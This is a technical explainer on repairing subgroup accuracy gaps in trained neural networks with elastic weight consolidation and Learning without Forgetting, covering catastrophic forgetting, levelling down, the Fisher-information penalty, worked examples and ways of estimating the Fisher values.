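# Elastic Weight Consolidation and Learning without Forgetting: Repairing Subgroup Disparities in a Trained Model

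## What it means to repair a model without losing what it knows

A neural network can perform well on average but badly for one group of people or inputs. Repairing it means training it further to reduce errors on that group without adding errors elsewhere. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and Learning without Forgetting (LwF), both from 2016, are methods for avoiding those added errors by keeping the network close to what it did before during the new training.

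In *BM-CL*, Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort bird photographs from a dataset called Waterbirds into landbirds and waterbirds. It did well when the background suited the bird and much worse when it didn't. Averaged over five training runs, its accuracy was 99.5% for landbirds against land and 94.5% for waterbirds against water, but 79.6% for landbirds against water and 72.8% for waterbirds against land.

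The obvious fix is to train a new model from the start. Companies tend to do this, periodically retraining the whole network on all the data despite the expense, according to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. The expense hardly matters for a few thousand bird photographs, but it is serious for a large model. The original data may also be out of reach. Li and Hoiem noted in *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) that old data can be unrecorded, proprietary or too cumbersome to reuse. Retraining may not help either. The 72.8% figure varied by only about 1.3 points across the five runs, so another run on the same photographs with the same objective would most likely produce the same gap.

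The alternative is to change the trained network (the old model) into a repaired model that does better on the mismatched birds and about as well on the rest.

### Where the gap comes from

The weights are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the bird classifier has more than twenty million of them. For each photograph, the network combines the pixels with the weights to produce a probability for each label, say 0.9 for landbird and 0.1 for waterbird. The label with the higher probability is the network's answer.

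Training needs a score for how wrong those probabilities are, which is the loss. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the bird above really is a landbird, the loss is 0.11; if it is a waterbird, the loss is 2.30. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

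$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient and η for the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands of times. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from the weights from an earlier training run. Plain fine-tuning adds nothing to protect the earlier performance.

Standard training minimises the average loss over all training examples. With several groups, that average is

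$$L(\theta) = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} \, L_g(\theta)$$

where L_g is the average loss on group g and n_g/n is the group's share of the data. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs. Landbirds on land make up 3,498 of them, or 73%, and waterbirds on land make up 56, or 1.2%. If both groups start at the same loss, halving the loss on the small one lowers the average by as much as a cut of under 1% on the large one.

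Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) deliberately created this skew in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of each kind of bird on the matching one. A network that classifies images only by whether the background is water will therefore be right on 95% of the training images. The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that holds for most training examples but has nothing to do with what makes the label true.

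Models also learn shortcuts outside toy datasets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. They also describe a general tendency behind such cases, in which networks rely on the simplest cue when several predict the label. Validation data usually contain the same shortcut, so average accuracy stays high and nobody notices the problem.

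When Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks to the end, the networks classified every training photograph correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but reached only 60.0% accuracy on unseen photographs from their worst group. They had memorised the rare group rather than simply neglected it, and memorising 56 pictures taught them little about new ones. This matters for repairs because once the loss on those pictures is close to zero, there is almost no gradient left to learn from. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, training for the worst group gave only 41.1% worst-group accuracy, which rose to 88.3% when Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early.

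Gaps can also arise because a group has few examples, unreliable labels or harder cases, not only because the model learned a shortcut. More training does not fix unreliable labels.

### Why fixing one group damages another

When a developer fine-tunes the old model on corrective data, meaning examples chosen to fix its errors, the model makes fewer errors on those examples, but its performance elsewhere can drop, sometimes by a lot. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier performance caused by training on new data.

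Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990, recounted by van de Ven and colleagues, showed that simple networks lost most of what they had learned after only a little training on something else. Researchers had expected less forgetting. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers guessed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn them if the training mixes examples of the two.

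Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, ran an experiment on language models that closely resembles a repair. They tested Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, then fine-tuned it on the questions it got wrong. The model learned 168 of these but forgot 188 that it had previously answered correctly, a net loss of 20. A larger model from the same family also lost more than it gained on MMLU, but on science questions it gained 62 and lost only 19.

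The cause shows up in a single gradient step. Write L_keep for the loss on the examples whose performance should survive (the retention data) and L_fix for the loss on the corrective data. After one small step on the corrective data, the retained loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{keep}} \approx -\eta \; \nabla L_{\text{keep}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{fix}}$$

The dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, similar weight changes reduce the loss on both sets of examples, so the repair helps both. If it is negative, each step that reduces the loss on the corrective data raises the retained loss.

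A weight adds to this sum only if both losses depend on it. If two groups used entirely separate weights, repairing the model for one could not harm the other. But real networks use nearly all their weights for both groups. In Yang and colleagues' models, roughly half to three quarters of the weights had conflicting gradients.

Their data fit the formula well. Among the MMLU questions with a negative sum, the small Qwen model forgot 48.9% of the third with the strongest conflict and 1.4% of the third with the weakest. But the formula is an approximation for small steps, and a repair takes many steps, during which the gradients change.

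Forgetting can also affect one group and not another. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (Park, Kim and Whang, 2024) shows this with three clusters of synthetic points. A network first learned classes 0 and 1, then class 2, whose points lie close to those of class 1. The gradient for class 2 was at 127° to the gradient for class 1, so their dot product was negative, and at 88° to the gradient for class 0, so that dot product was about zero. Accuracy dropped on class 1 but not on class 0. The groups most at risk are therefore those that look like the corrective data but have a different label. For the bird classifier, training on waterbirds against land should mostly put at risk the accuracy on landbirds against land, which is 99.5%.

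It may not be possible to undo forgetting after training. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in language models to the output weights for words that rarely occur in the new training text. Editing those weights after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Changing the optimiser during training prevented 39% to 68% of it in the runs that trained stably.

### Closing a gap from the top

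Fairness researchers call a similar problem "levelling down", which means narrowing a gap between groups partly by making results worse for the advantaged group.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can relabel some uncertain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk". This catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans, which is a sensible trade. At some point, relabelling more Black patients would cause too many unnecessary scans, but a gap remains. The developer can still close it by relabelling uncertain white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This last step makes the detection rates equal, but it leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and no Black patient better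 off.

Common methods take that second step automatically, though nobody would choose it on purpose. They look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition, and they lose the least accuracy by flipping the least certain predictions in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues object specifically to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. Losses that are necessary for a gain elsewhere are harder to judge.

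*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) compared a range of fairness methods for image classifiers on CelebA. It found that every existing method narrowed the measured gap between groups but lowered accuracy even for the worst-off group. Lowering accuracy can always narrow the gap, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap. Only the paper's own technique, which generates extra synthetic training images, raised the worst-off group's accuracy.

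Later work has had mixed results. In 2025, Mansilla and colleagues raised accuracy for the worst-off group with several standard methods. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two standard fixes on models that predict students' answers, and the gap between groups barely changed in all but one case. In that case, the fix nearly closed the gap by making the model much worse at prediction, with its AUC falling from 0.839 to 0.711. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

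### The numbers that judge a repair

A single figure won't catch all of this. Five are in common use, and the bird classifier supplies an example of each:

- Overall accuracy is the share of all test examples the model gets right (88.2%).
- Group-averaged accuracy is the plain mean of the groups' accuracies, so a tiny group counts as much as a huge one (86.6%).
- Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model serves worst (72.8%).
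- Advantaged-group accuracy is the accuracy on a group where the old model beats its group average. Landbirds on land (99.5%) and waterbirds on water (94.5%) both qualify.
- The gap is the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's (26.7 points).

Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of groups in the test set. The 88.2% comes from a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Weighting the same four group accuracies by their shares of the training data gives about 97%, and the model would then appear to have little wrong with it.

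Here is an invented case, with 900 test examples from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one. The gap is in percentage points and all other figures are percentages. The disadvantaged group is the worst group in every row.

| | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Gap | Group average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95 | 75 | 20 | 85.0 | 93.0 |
| Repair A | 80 | 75 | 5 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
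| Repair B | 76 | 73 | 3 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| Repair C | 88 | 86 | 2 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Repair D | 94 | 84 | 10 | 89.0 | 93.0 |

Repair A removes three quarters of the gap without helping either group. Repair B makes both groups worse and has an even smaller gap. Ranking the models by gap alone would wrongly put B well ahead of D, because D classifies nine more people correctly in the disadvantaged group and nine fewer in the advantaged one. Overall accuracy doesn't show the disadvantaged group's improvement either, since the nine gained and nine lost leave it at 93.0.

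Repair C is hard to judge because it has the best worst-group accuracy in the table but makes 63 new errors in the advantaged group while removing 11 in the other. Whether that is acceptable can't be decided from accuracy figures alone, because it depends on how much harm an error does and to whom.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst group's accuracy instead of by the gap. That rules out A and B but doesn't measure the accuracy lost in C, so a repair should be reported with the advantaged group's accuracy as well, and preferably every group's. Keeping the labels "advantaged" and "disadvantaged" as they were under the old model also helps to reveal a repair that merely swaps the two groups' places.

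Measurements on small groups are noisy. If a model has 75% accuracy on a group of 100 examples, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a 3-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Delzer and Bender found that having too few minority examples in the validation data made choosing between models unreliable.

### Is levelling down a kind of forgetting?

Mansilla and colleagues argue that training that favours the disadvantaged groups overwrites what the model learned about the advantaged ones, so methods for reducing forgetting should also reduce levelling down. The idea is attractive because the gradient formula above applies equally well to groups and to tasks. Their explanation doesn't cover everything, however.

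In the cancer example, the system forgets nothing, since it can tell the patients apart as well as before and only its decisions have changed. A penalty against forgetting won't help much if the training objective rewards equal numbers.

Part of the network's 99.5% accuracy on landbirds against land probably comes from using the background as a shortcut. If a repair stops the network from relying on backgrounds, accuracy on that group may drop a little even though the network has lost no knowledge about birds. Protecting the old behaviour too firmly would also preserve the shortcut.

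Repairing a model is also only loosely comparable to learning a new task. In the classic setting, a network learns one task and then a different one, perhaps with new labels. If the network is told which task it is being given, it can use a separate output layer for each. Using a separate network for each task would avoid forgetting entirely. A repair can't rely on these options because the labels stay the same, one output layer has to work for every group, and the model typically isn't told which group an example belongs to.

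The closest match in the research literature is domain-incremental learning, which *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) defines as learning in which the inputs change but each class keeps its meaning. Mansilla and colleagues use both this term and "task-incremental", but the first fits better. The match is still imperfect because they fine-tune on the same dataset as before, with more emphasis on the groups on which the model does badly.

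Repairing a model differs from teaching it a second task in two practical ways. First, the old data are often still available, so a developer can mix them into the new training. This is the standard way to prevent forgetting, and EWC and LwF have to be compared against it. Second, the old model's behaviour is partly wrong, so the developer has to decide which behaviour to preserve instead of trying to keep all of it, as they would when adding a second task. Mansilla and colleagues preserve only the model's behaviour on the advantaged groups.

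Neither method was originally meant for repair. Li and Hoiem designed LwF in 2016 to add new recognition tasks to an image network when the data for its existing tasks were no longer available. LwF records the old network's output probabilities on the new images and penalises departures from them during training.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced EWC the same year, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), so that one network could learn a series of tasks without returning to the earlier tasks' data. EWC penalises changes to the network's weights rather than to its outputs, with the heaviest penalties on the weights that matter most to the earlier tasks.

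## How elastic weight consolidation works

A small change to one weight can ruin a model's old performance, while a large change to another has almost no effect. Penalising every change equally would therefore be wasteful, so EWC scales the penalty on each weight by an estimate of the damage a change would do:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

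L_new is the loss on the corrective data (L_fix in the gradient formula above). θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ_i* is its value in the old model. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. The penalty strength λ sets how much retention matters relative to the repair. With λ at zero, the formula reduces to plain fine-tuning. If every F_i is equal, the penalty becomes a uniform L2 penalty, which holds all weights to their old values equally strongly.

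The method is called "elastic" because Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. "Consolidation" comes from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger and stay that way while it learns other things, and the mouse loses the skill if experimenters erase the strengthened synapses.

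The method works only if a good solution to the new problem lies near the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues think this is likely in a large network, because many different settings of its weights give the same performance.

### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

Ideally, a developer would minimise the losses on the old and new data together. EWC replaces the old loss with an approximation that takes little compute and no longer needs the old data. The derivation here follows Huszár's *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017), which spells out some steps that Kirkpatrick and colleagues skip.

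Bayes' rule says how data should change the probabilities of competing explanations, which here are different settings of the weights. The probability of a setting before seeing the data is the prior, and its probability afterwards is the posterior. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability that this setting gives to the observed labels. When the data come in two batches, the posterior from the first batch serves as the prior for the second. In logarithms:

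$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new data, summed over the examples. The second contains everything the old data imply about the weights. The equation is exact if the two batches are independent given the weights. A developer who could store the second term could delete the old data, train on the new data alone and reach the same answer as someone who trained on both.

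But the second term is a function of all the weights at once, and no computer could store it for a network with twenty million of them. The Laplace approximation keeps only its shape close to the old weights, using a Taylor series. The slope at θ* is zero if the old training reached a minimum, so the first thing left after the constant is the curvature:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} (\theta - \theta^*)^\top H \, (\theta - \theta^*) + \text{constant}$$

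H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along each weight, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights interact. This amounts to treating the posterior as a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the old weights and narrow in directions where a small move does a lot of harm.

Second derivatives are expensive to compute for a large network. EWC therefore replaces H with N_old × F, where N_old is the number of old examples and F is the Fisher information matrix. It then keeps only the diagonal of F. For weight i, the diagonal entry is

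$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x} \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right]_{\theta = \theta^*}$$

To compute a weight's Fisher information, the method takes an input x from the retention data and draws a label y from the old model's probabilities for x. It then squares the derivative of that label's log-probability with respect to the weight, and averages the squares over many inputs and labels. This needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training already computes. The average is never negative, so moving a weight away from its old value can't lower the penalty.

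The last step replaces N_old with the adjustable λ. If L_new is an average over N_new examples instead of a sum, the derivation implies λ = N_old/N_new, but in practice developers tune λ.

The penalty also has a non-Bayesian interpretation. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) describes the diagonal entries as measuring how much the network's output would change if each weight changed slightly. More precisely, half the sum of F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)² approximates the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old model's predictions and the new model's, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. EWC therefore protects the old model's predictions on the retention data whether they are right or wrong. If the bird classifier's retention data included many misclassified waterbirds on land backgrounds, EWC would help preserve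 the errors that the repair should remove.

### What each approximation discards

EWC drops the slope term from the Taylor series of the old loss, which is safe only at a minimum. A repair may not start at one, because the developer may have stopped the old training early or the retention data may cover only some of the groups in the training set. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes of the individual groups' losses can cancel out without each being zero. If the slope of the retained loss isn't zero, even the first steps of the repair can raise that loss, as in the gradient formula above. EWC doesn't prevent this, because its penalty has zero gradient at the old weights, so its first step is identical to that of plain fine-tuning.

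The series also drops every term after the curvature term, so the approximation can be good for small changes in the weights but badly wrong for large ones, and it contains no information about good settings far away. Huszár notes that with finite data the Laplace approximation tends to make the posterior too narrow, which overstates how precisely the data determine the weights.

In Huszár's derivation, replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix relies on the old model's predictions being nearly perfect. This assumption is reasonable for landbirds pictured against land, but less so for a group where the old classifier makes many errors. EWC also ignores the prior that applied before any training. In ordinary practice, that prior corresponds to weight decay, which pulls every weight mildly towards zero.

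Keeping only the diagonal discards much more information. Some simplification is unavoidable, because the full matrix for twenty million weights has 400 trillion entries. Suppose the old loss depends only on the sum of two weights, as 50(θ₁ + θ₂)², and both weights start at zero. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss unchanged. But the diagonal entries are both 100, so EWC with λ = 1 gives this change a penalty of 100. Raising both weights by 1 increases the loss by 200 but also gets a penalty of 100, so the penalty is too high for the first change and too low for the second.

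*Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) instead uses a block-diagonal approximation, which keeps interactions between weights in the same block and represents each block as a product of smaller matrices.

### The procedure

A developer repairing a model with EWC would go through these steps:

1. Save a copy of the old model's weights, θ*.
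2. Choose the retention data. For the bird classifier, these might be landbirds against land and waterbirds against water.
3. Run the old model on the retention data and compute F_i for every weight. Implementations differ in how they do this, and the choice affects which values of λ work.
4. Choose a penalty strength λ.
5. Train on the corrective data, starting from θ* and updating each weight by

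$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \left[ \frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_i} + \lambda F_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*) \right]$$

6. Measure the accuracy of the repaired model on every group, then repeat steps 4 and 5 with other values of λ.

The second term in the brackets is the pull of the spring. This pull grows as the weight moves away from its old value, until it balances the pull from the corrective data.

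The procedure needs the retention data only to compute the Fisher values and, at the end, to measure accuracy. During training it stores three numbers per weight (the current value, the old value and F_i), and the extra calculation at each step is small. A large λ can require a smaller step size η. With plain gradient steps, if η × λ × F_i is greater than 2 for some weight, the penalty makes the weight overshoot its old value by more each time, and training diverges.

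### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, both zero in the old model, with Fisher values of 100 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that EWC's approximation is exactly right, so the increase in the old loss is

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2} (100\,\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$$

The corrective data would be best served by setting both weights to 1, and the new loss has a curvature of 4 in each direction:

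$$L_{\text{new}} = 2(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + 2(\theta_2 - 1)^2$$

At the minimum of the combined loss, the two pulls on each weight balance, so 4(θ_i − 1) + λF_iθ_i = 0. Therefore

$$\theta_i = \frac{4}{4 + \lambda F_i}$$

With λ = 1, the first weight moves to 4/104, or about 0.04, and the second to 4/5, or 0.80. The table compares this with the alternatives. The strength of the uniform penalty is set to give the same new loss as EWC with λ = 1.

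| | Weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | (0, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | (1, 1) | 50.5 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty | (0.31, 0.31) | 4.7 | 1.93 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.04, 0.80) | 0.39 | 1.93 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | (0.29, 0.98) | 4.6 | 1.02 |

Plain fine-tuning completes the repair but causes a large old loss, nearly all of it from the first weight. The uniform penalty and EWC with λ = 1 both remove about half of the new loss, but the uniform penalty causes twelve times as much old loss because it moves the first weight as far as the second, even though moving the first raises the old loss more. With λ reduced to 0.1, EWC has about the same old loss as the uniform penalty and roughly half the new loss.

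EWC's gain comes mostly from the second weight, though. The new loss starts at 4, with each weight contributing 2. EWC with λ = 1 cuts the second weight's contribution to 0.08 but the first weight's only to 1.85.

### When EWC blocks the repair

Now suppose the repair depends on the first weight alone, so the new loss is 2(θ₁ − 1)². With λ = 1, EWC again moves this weight to 0.04. This repairs very little, since the new loss only falls from 2 to 1.85. Reducing λ to 0.01 would move the weight to 0.8 and lower the new loss to 0.08, but the old loss would then be 32.

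EWC has no advantage over a uniform penalty here. Only one weight needs to move, so both methods give the same trade-off curve, which shows the combinations of retained performance and repair gain that a developer can get by varying the penalty strength. No other method could beat that curve, because the same number determines both losses.

The result is different when changing either weight can reduce the new loss. Let the new loss be 2(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)², which depends only on the sum of the weights. EWC with λ = 1 moves the weights to about (0.01, 0.79), which reduces the new loss from 2 to 0.08 with an old loss of only 0.32. A uniform penalty that reaches the same new loss moves both weights to 0.40 and gives an old loss of 8.1. EWC is most useful when a repair can avoid the important weights, and real networks, with their millions of weights, may offer many such repairs.

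Repairing a shortcut may require changing the weights that elastic weight consolidation protects. If the bird classifier relies on the background to recognise landbirds on land, the weights that carry the background signal will have high Fisher values on those photographs. A repair might be able to leave those weights unchanged, for example by strengthening the weights that respond to the bird itself until they outweigh the background. But a developer can't determine from the Fisher values whether such a repair exists, because those values are computed from the retention data and contain no information about what the repair needs.

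Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digit-recognition tasks and compared each pair's Fisher values layer by layer. When the tasks differed only in a scrambled square of 8 by 8 pixels, the network relied on similar weights for both in every layer. When the square was 26 by 26 pixels, nearly the whole image, the early layers used more separate weights, but the layers near the output still overlapped because the labels were the same. This gives some reason for concern because the groups in a repair normally share the same labels and kind of input. They are therefore more like the tasks that differed only in the small square, and the network is likely to use many of the same weights for both groups.

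Overlap does no harm if both groups need the same change. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that forgetting is worst when tasks are moderately similar. In their mathematical model, training on new images doesn't change the network's outputs on the old ones if the network represents the two sets completely differently. If the two tasks are identical, the new training simply continues the old. In between, the images share features but require different answers. Waterbirds and landbirds against land backgrounds probably fall in this middle range.

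To find where in a network forgetting happens, Ramasesh and colleagues also trained networks on a second image task and then reset a block of layers to the weights it had before that training. Resetting the layers closest to the output restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting those closest to the input helped much less. Strengthening the EWC penalty kept the network's internal responses to images more stable, especially in the layers near the output. If a repair requires new responses in those layers, a strong penalty will hinder it.

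### The first experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' main test in 2016 used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random way. Their network had no built-in assumptions about which pixels were neighbours, so the tasks were equally hard for it, but each needed a different solution. They trained the network on three tasks in a row, without returning to earlier data.

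With plain training, accuracy on the first task dropped quickly once training on the second began, and kept falling as training went on. A uniform penalty preserved accuracy on the first task much better, but the network couldn't learn the second one properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks while keeping high accuracy on the old ones. EWC had the same advantage in the two-weight example, and this result shows that the Fisher values contain useful information about real weights.

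The researchers then tried longer sequences of tasks and compared EWC with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They searched 50 combinations of settings for each experiment and allowed the dropout networks to stop training early. Accuracy with dropout still fell as they added tasks, whereas EWC's error rate rose only modestly.

Scrambled digits are an artificial test that favours EWC, because the network can use partly separate weights for each arrangement of the pixels. EWC also outperformed no protection on ordinary images in van de Ven's 2025 experiments, where a network learned five tasks in sequence, each with two classes of image. Average accuracy at the end was 99.1% with EWC and 85.4% without it on digits, and 84.9% with EWC and 69.5% without it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These figures are averages over 30 runs, with the best penalty strength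 for each method of computing the Fisher values. However, the network had a separate output layer for each task, which makes forgetting easier to avoid than in a repair.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a network to play ten Atari video games, switching between games and returning to each several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 with plain training. With EWC, the network learned several of the games but did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each.

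EWC was only partly responsible for this. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one for these games, and some were specific to a single game. The system also inferred which game it was playing and kept a short-term store of recent experience for each. A model under repair usually has none of these extras. The comparison with plain training still suggests that the penalty helped, but a developer can infer little from the total score about what EWC would achieve in a network with no game-specific parts.

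Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, later used Atari games to measure how much the penalty hinders new learning. They trained networks on one to five games before a final one, then compared the score on the final game with that of a network trained only on that game. After one earlier game, EWC reached 55% of the dedicated network's score, while plain fine-tuning reached 117%. Schwarz and colleagues attribute EWC's low score to the build-up of penalties from successive tasks. But EWC scored almost the same after five earlier games (54%), so a single penalty seems to have been enough to cause the problem.

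The result was better for similar tasks. When Schwarz and colleagues trained networks to navigate a series of related mazes, training on earlier mazes helped with the last one even under EWC, though less than under plain fine-tuning. Repairing a subgroup disparity is more like moving between related mazes than between Atari games, but EWC can still make the repair weaker than plain fine-tuning would.

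### Weights that only seem unimportant

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the Fisher values directly. They trained a network on one Atari game, added random noise to its weights and recorded how the score changed. One kind of noise was equally large for all weights, and another was larger for weights with low Fisher values, which EWC allows to change more. The second kind reduced the score less, whichever game the network had learned, so the Fisher values did identify weights that were safer to change.

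A third kind of noise affected only weights that the Fisher estimate rated as having no effect on the network's output. This noise lowered the score about as much as the second kind did, though it would not have changed the score if the estimate were right. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant, and that this was probably its main limitation.

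This can happen because EWC relies on approximations. A Fisher value describes the effect of a tiny change to one weight on its own. Larger changes, or changes to many weights together, can have quite different effects. In the two-weight example, suppose the second weight's true contribution to the old loss is ½θ₂² + 5θ₂⁴. The curvature at zero is still 1, so the weight's Fisher value stays the same and EWC still moves the weight to 0.8. The predicted increase in the old loss is 0.32, but the actual increase is 2.37.

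EWC lets the weights with the lowest Fisher values move furthest, where the approximation is least reliable. A small penalty at the end of training therefore does not prove that the repair preserved the old performance, so the developer still has to measure accuracy on each advantaged group.

### One penalty or several

A single repair needs one penalty, centred on the old weights. For multiple rounds of training, in their Atari experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept a separate penalty for each task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár objected that this counts the earliest data more than once. The weights after the second task already reflect the first task's penalty, so a penalty centred on them includes the first task's influence, and keeping the original penalty adds that influence again.

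In the example, the first repair moved the second weight from 0 to 0.8, the best compromise between the old data, with a curvature of 1, and the corrective data, with a curvature of 4. If a second repair has nothing to do with this weight, separate springs at 0 and 0.8, both with λ = 1, still pull it to 0.64 and undo part of the first repair. Huszár's version adds the Fisher values and uses a single spring centred on the latest weights, so the weight stays at 0.8.

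Schwarz and colleagues, who included EWC co-authors Razvan Pascanu and Raia Hadsell, tested a version of this idea that uses a single penalty and gradually reduces the influence of older tasks. On a sequence of 50 handwritten alphabets, it retained the first alphabet about as well as the original method while storing 446,000 numbers instead of 11.1 million. The double counting therefore seems to have done little damage in that experiment, perhaps because, as Huszár had pointed out, tuning the penalty strengths can partly hide it. A developer who repairs the same model repeatedly still has good reason to use the single penalty, since it needs less storage and does not pull the model back towards weights that an earlier repair deliberately changed.

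## Estimating which weights matter

EWC can protect the right weights only if its Fisher values are good estimates of how much each weight matters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave few details of how they computed theirs and released no code, so other researchers wrote their own versions. In 2025, van de Ven compared five of these versions and found that they needed very different penalty strengths and that some protected old performance slightly better than others.

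### Which label to use

The Fisher formula averages over inputs and, for each input, over the labels that the old model might give it. Suppose the bird classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for landbird and 0.1 for waterbird. It gets these from two raw scores, or logits, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the landbird logit rises slightly, the log-probability of "landbird" rises at a rate of 0.1 and that of "waterbird" falls at a rate of 0.9. The squares of these derivatives are 0.01 and 0.81. There are four common ways to get a single value from them:

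- The exact method weights each square by the model's own probability for that label, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.
- The sampled-label method draws one label from those probabilities. It gives 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 otherwise, so it also averages 0.09 over many photographs.
- The most-likely-label method always uses "landbird" here and gives 0.01.
- The true-label method, or "empirical Fisher", gives 0.01 if the bird is a landbird and 0.81 if it is a waterbird.

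The exact method needs a separate gradient for every label. This takes little compute with two labels, but a lot for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of words. Sampling one label takes less compute and gives an estimate that is correct on average, though noisier.

The true-label method also agrees with the exact one on average if the model's probabilities are accurate, so that nine in ten such photographs show landbirds. In a repair, the probabilities are often inaccurate. The true-label value is too low when a network has memorised its training photographs, because it is right about nearly all of them, and too high on a group where the model is often confidently wrong.

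Mansilla and colleagues use the most likely label, which gives values that are too low for confident predictions. With two labels, if the likelier one has probability p, the exact value is p(1 − p) and theirs is (1 − p)². The exact value is 9 times as large as theirs at p = 0.9 and 99 times as large at p = 0.99.

### Batches and sample sizes

The formula squares each example's gradient and then averages the squares. The order matters because, for two examples with gradients of 3 and −3, squaring first gives 9, while averaging first gives 0. PyTorch, the software behind most of this research, normally returns only the combined gradient of a whole batch. Many programs square that combined gradient, including Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular continual-learning libraries, so van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common version in the literature.

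Near a minimum of the old loss, the gradients of individual examples mostly cancel out, so squaring the average gradient of a random batch of 128 examples gives a value about 128 times too small.

The table shows van de Ven's results on CIFAR-10, with each version at its best penalty strength.

| Fisher estimate | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9 | 972 |
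| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| Sampled label | 83.8 | 817 |
| True label | 83.3 | 817 |
| True label, batches of 128 | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

The choice of estimate made a difference of at most 1.6 points, so it mattered far less than whether EWC was used at all. Van de Ven calls the exact method substantially better, but each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the evidence for this is fairly weak. On the digit tasks, all five versions did about equally well. However, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so a developer who copies λ from one program to another could end up with almost no penalty.

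When computing time is short, van de Ven recommends using fewer examples instead of a cruder formula. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the exact method added 345 seconds to training when it used all the examples and 41 seconds when it used 500. Ramasesh and colleagues found that 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate on the same dataset.

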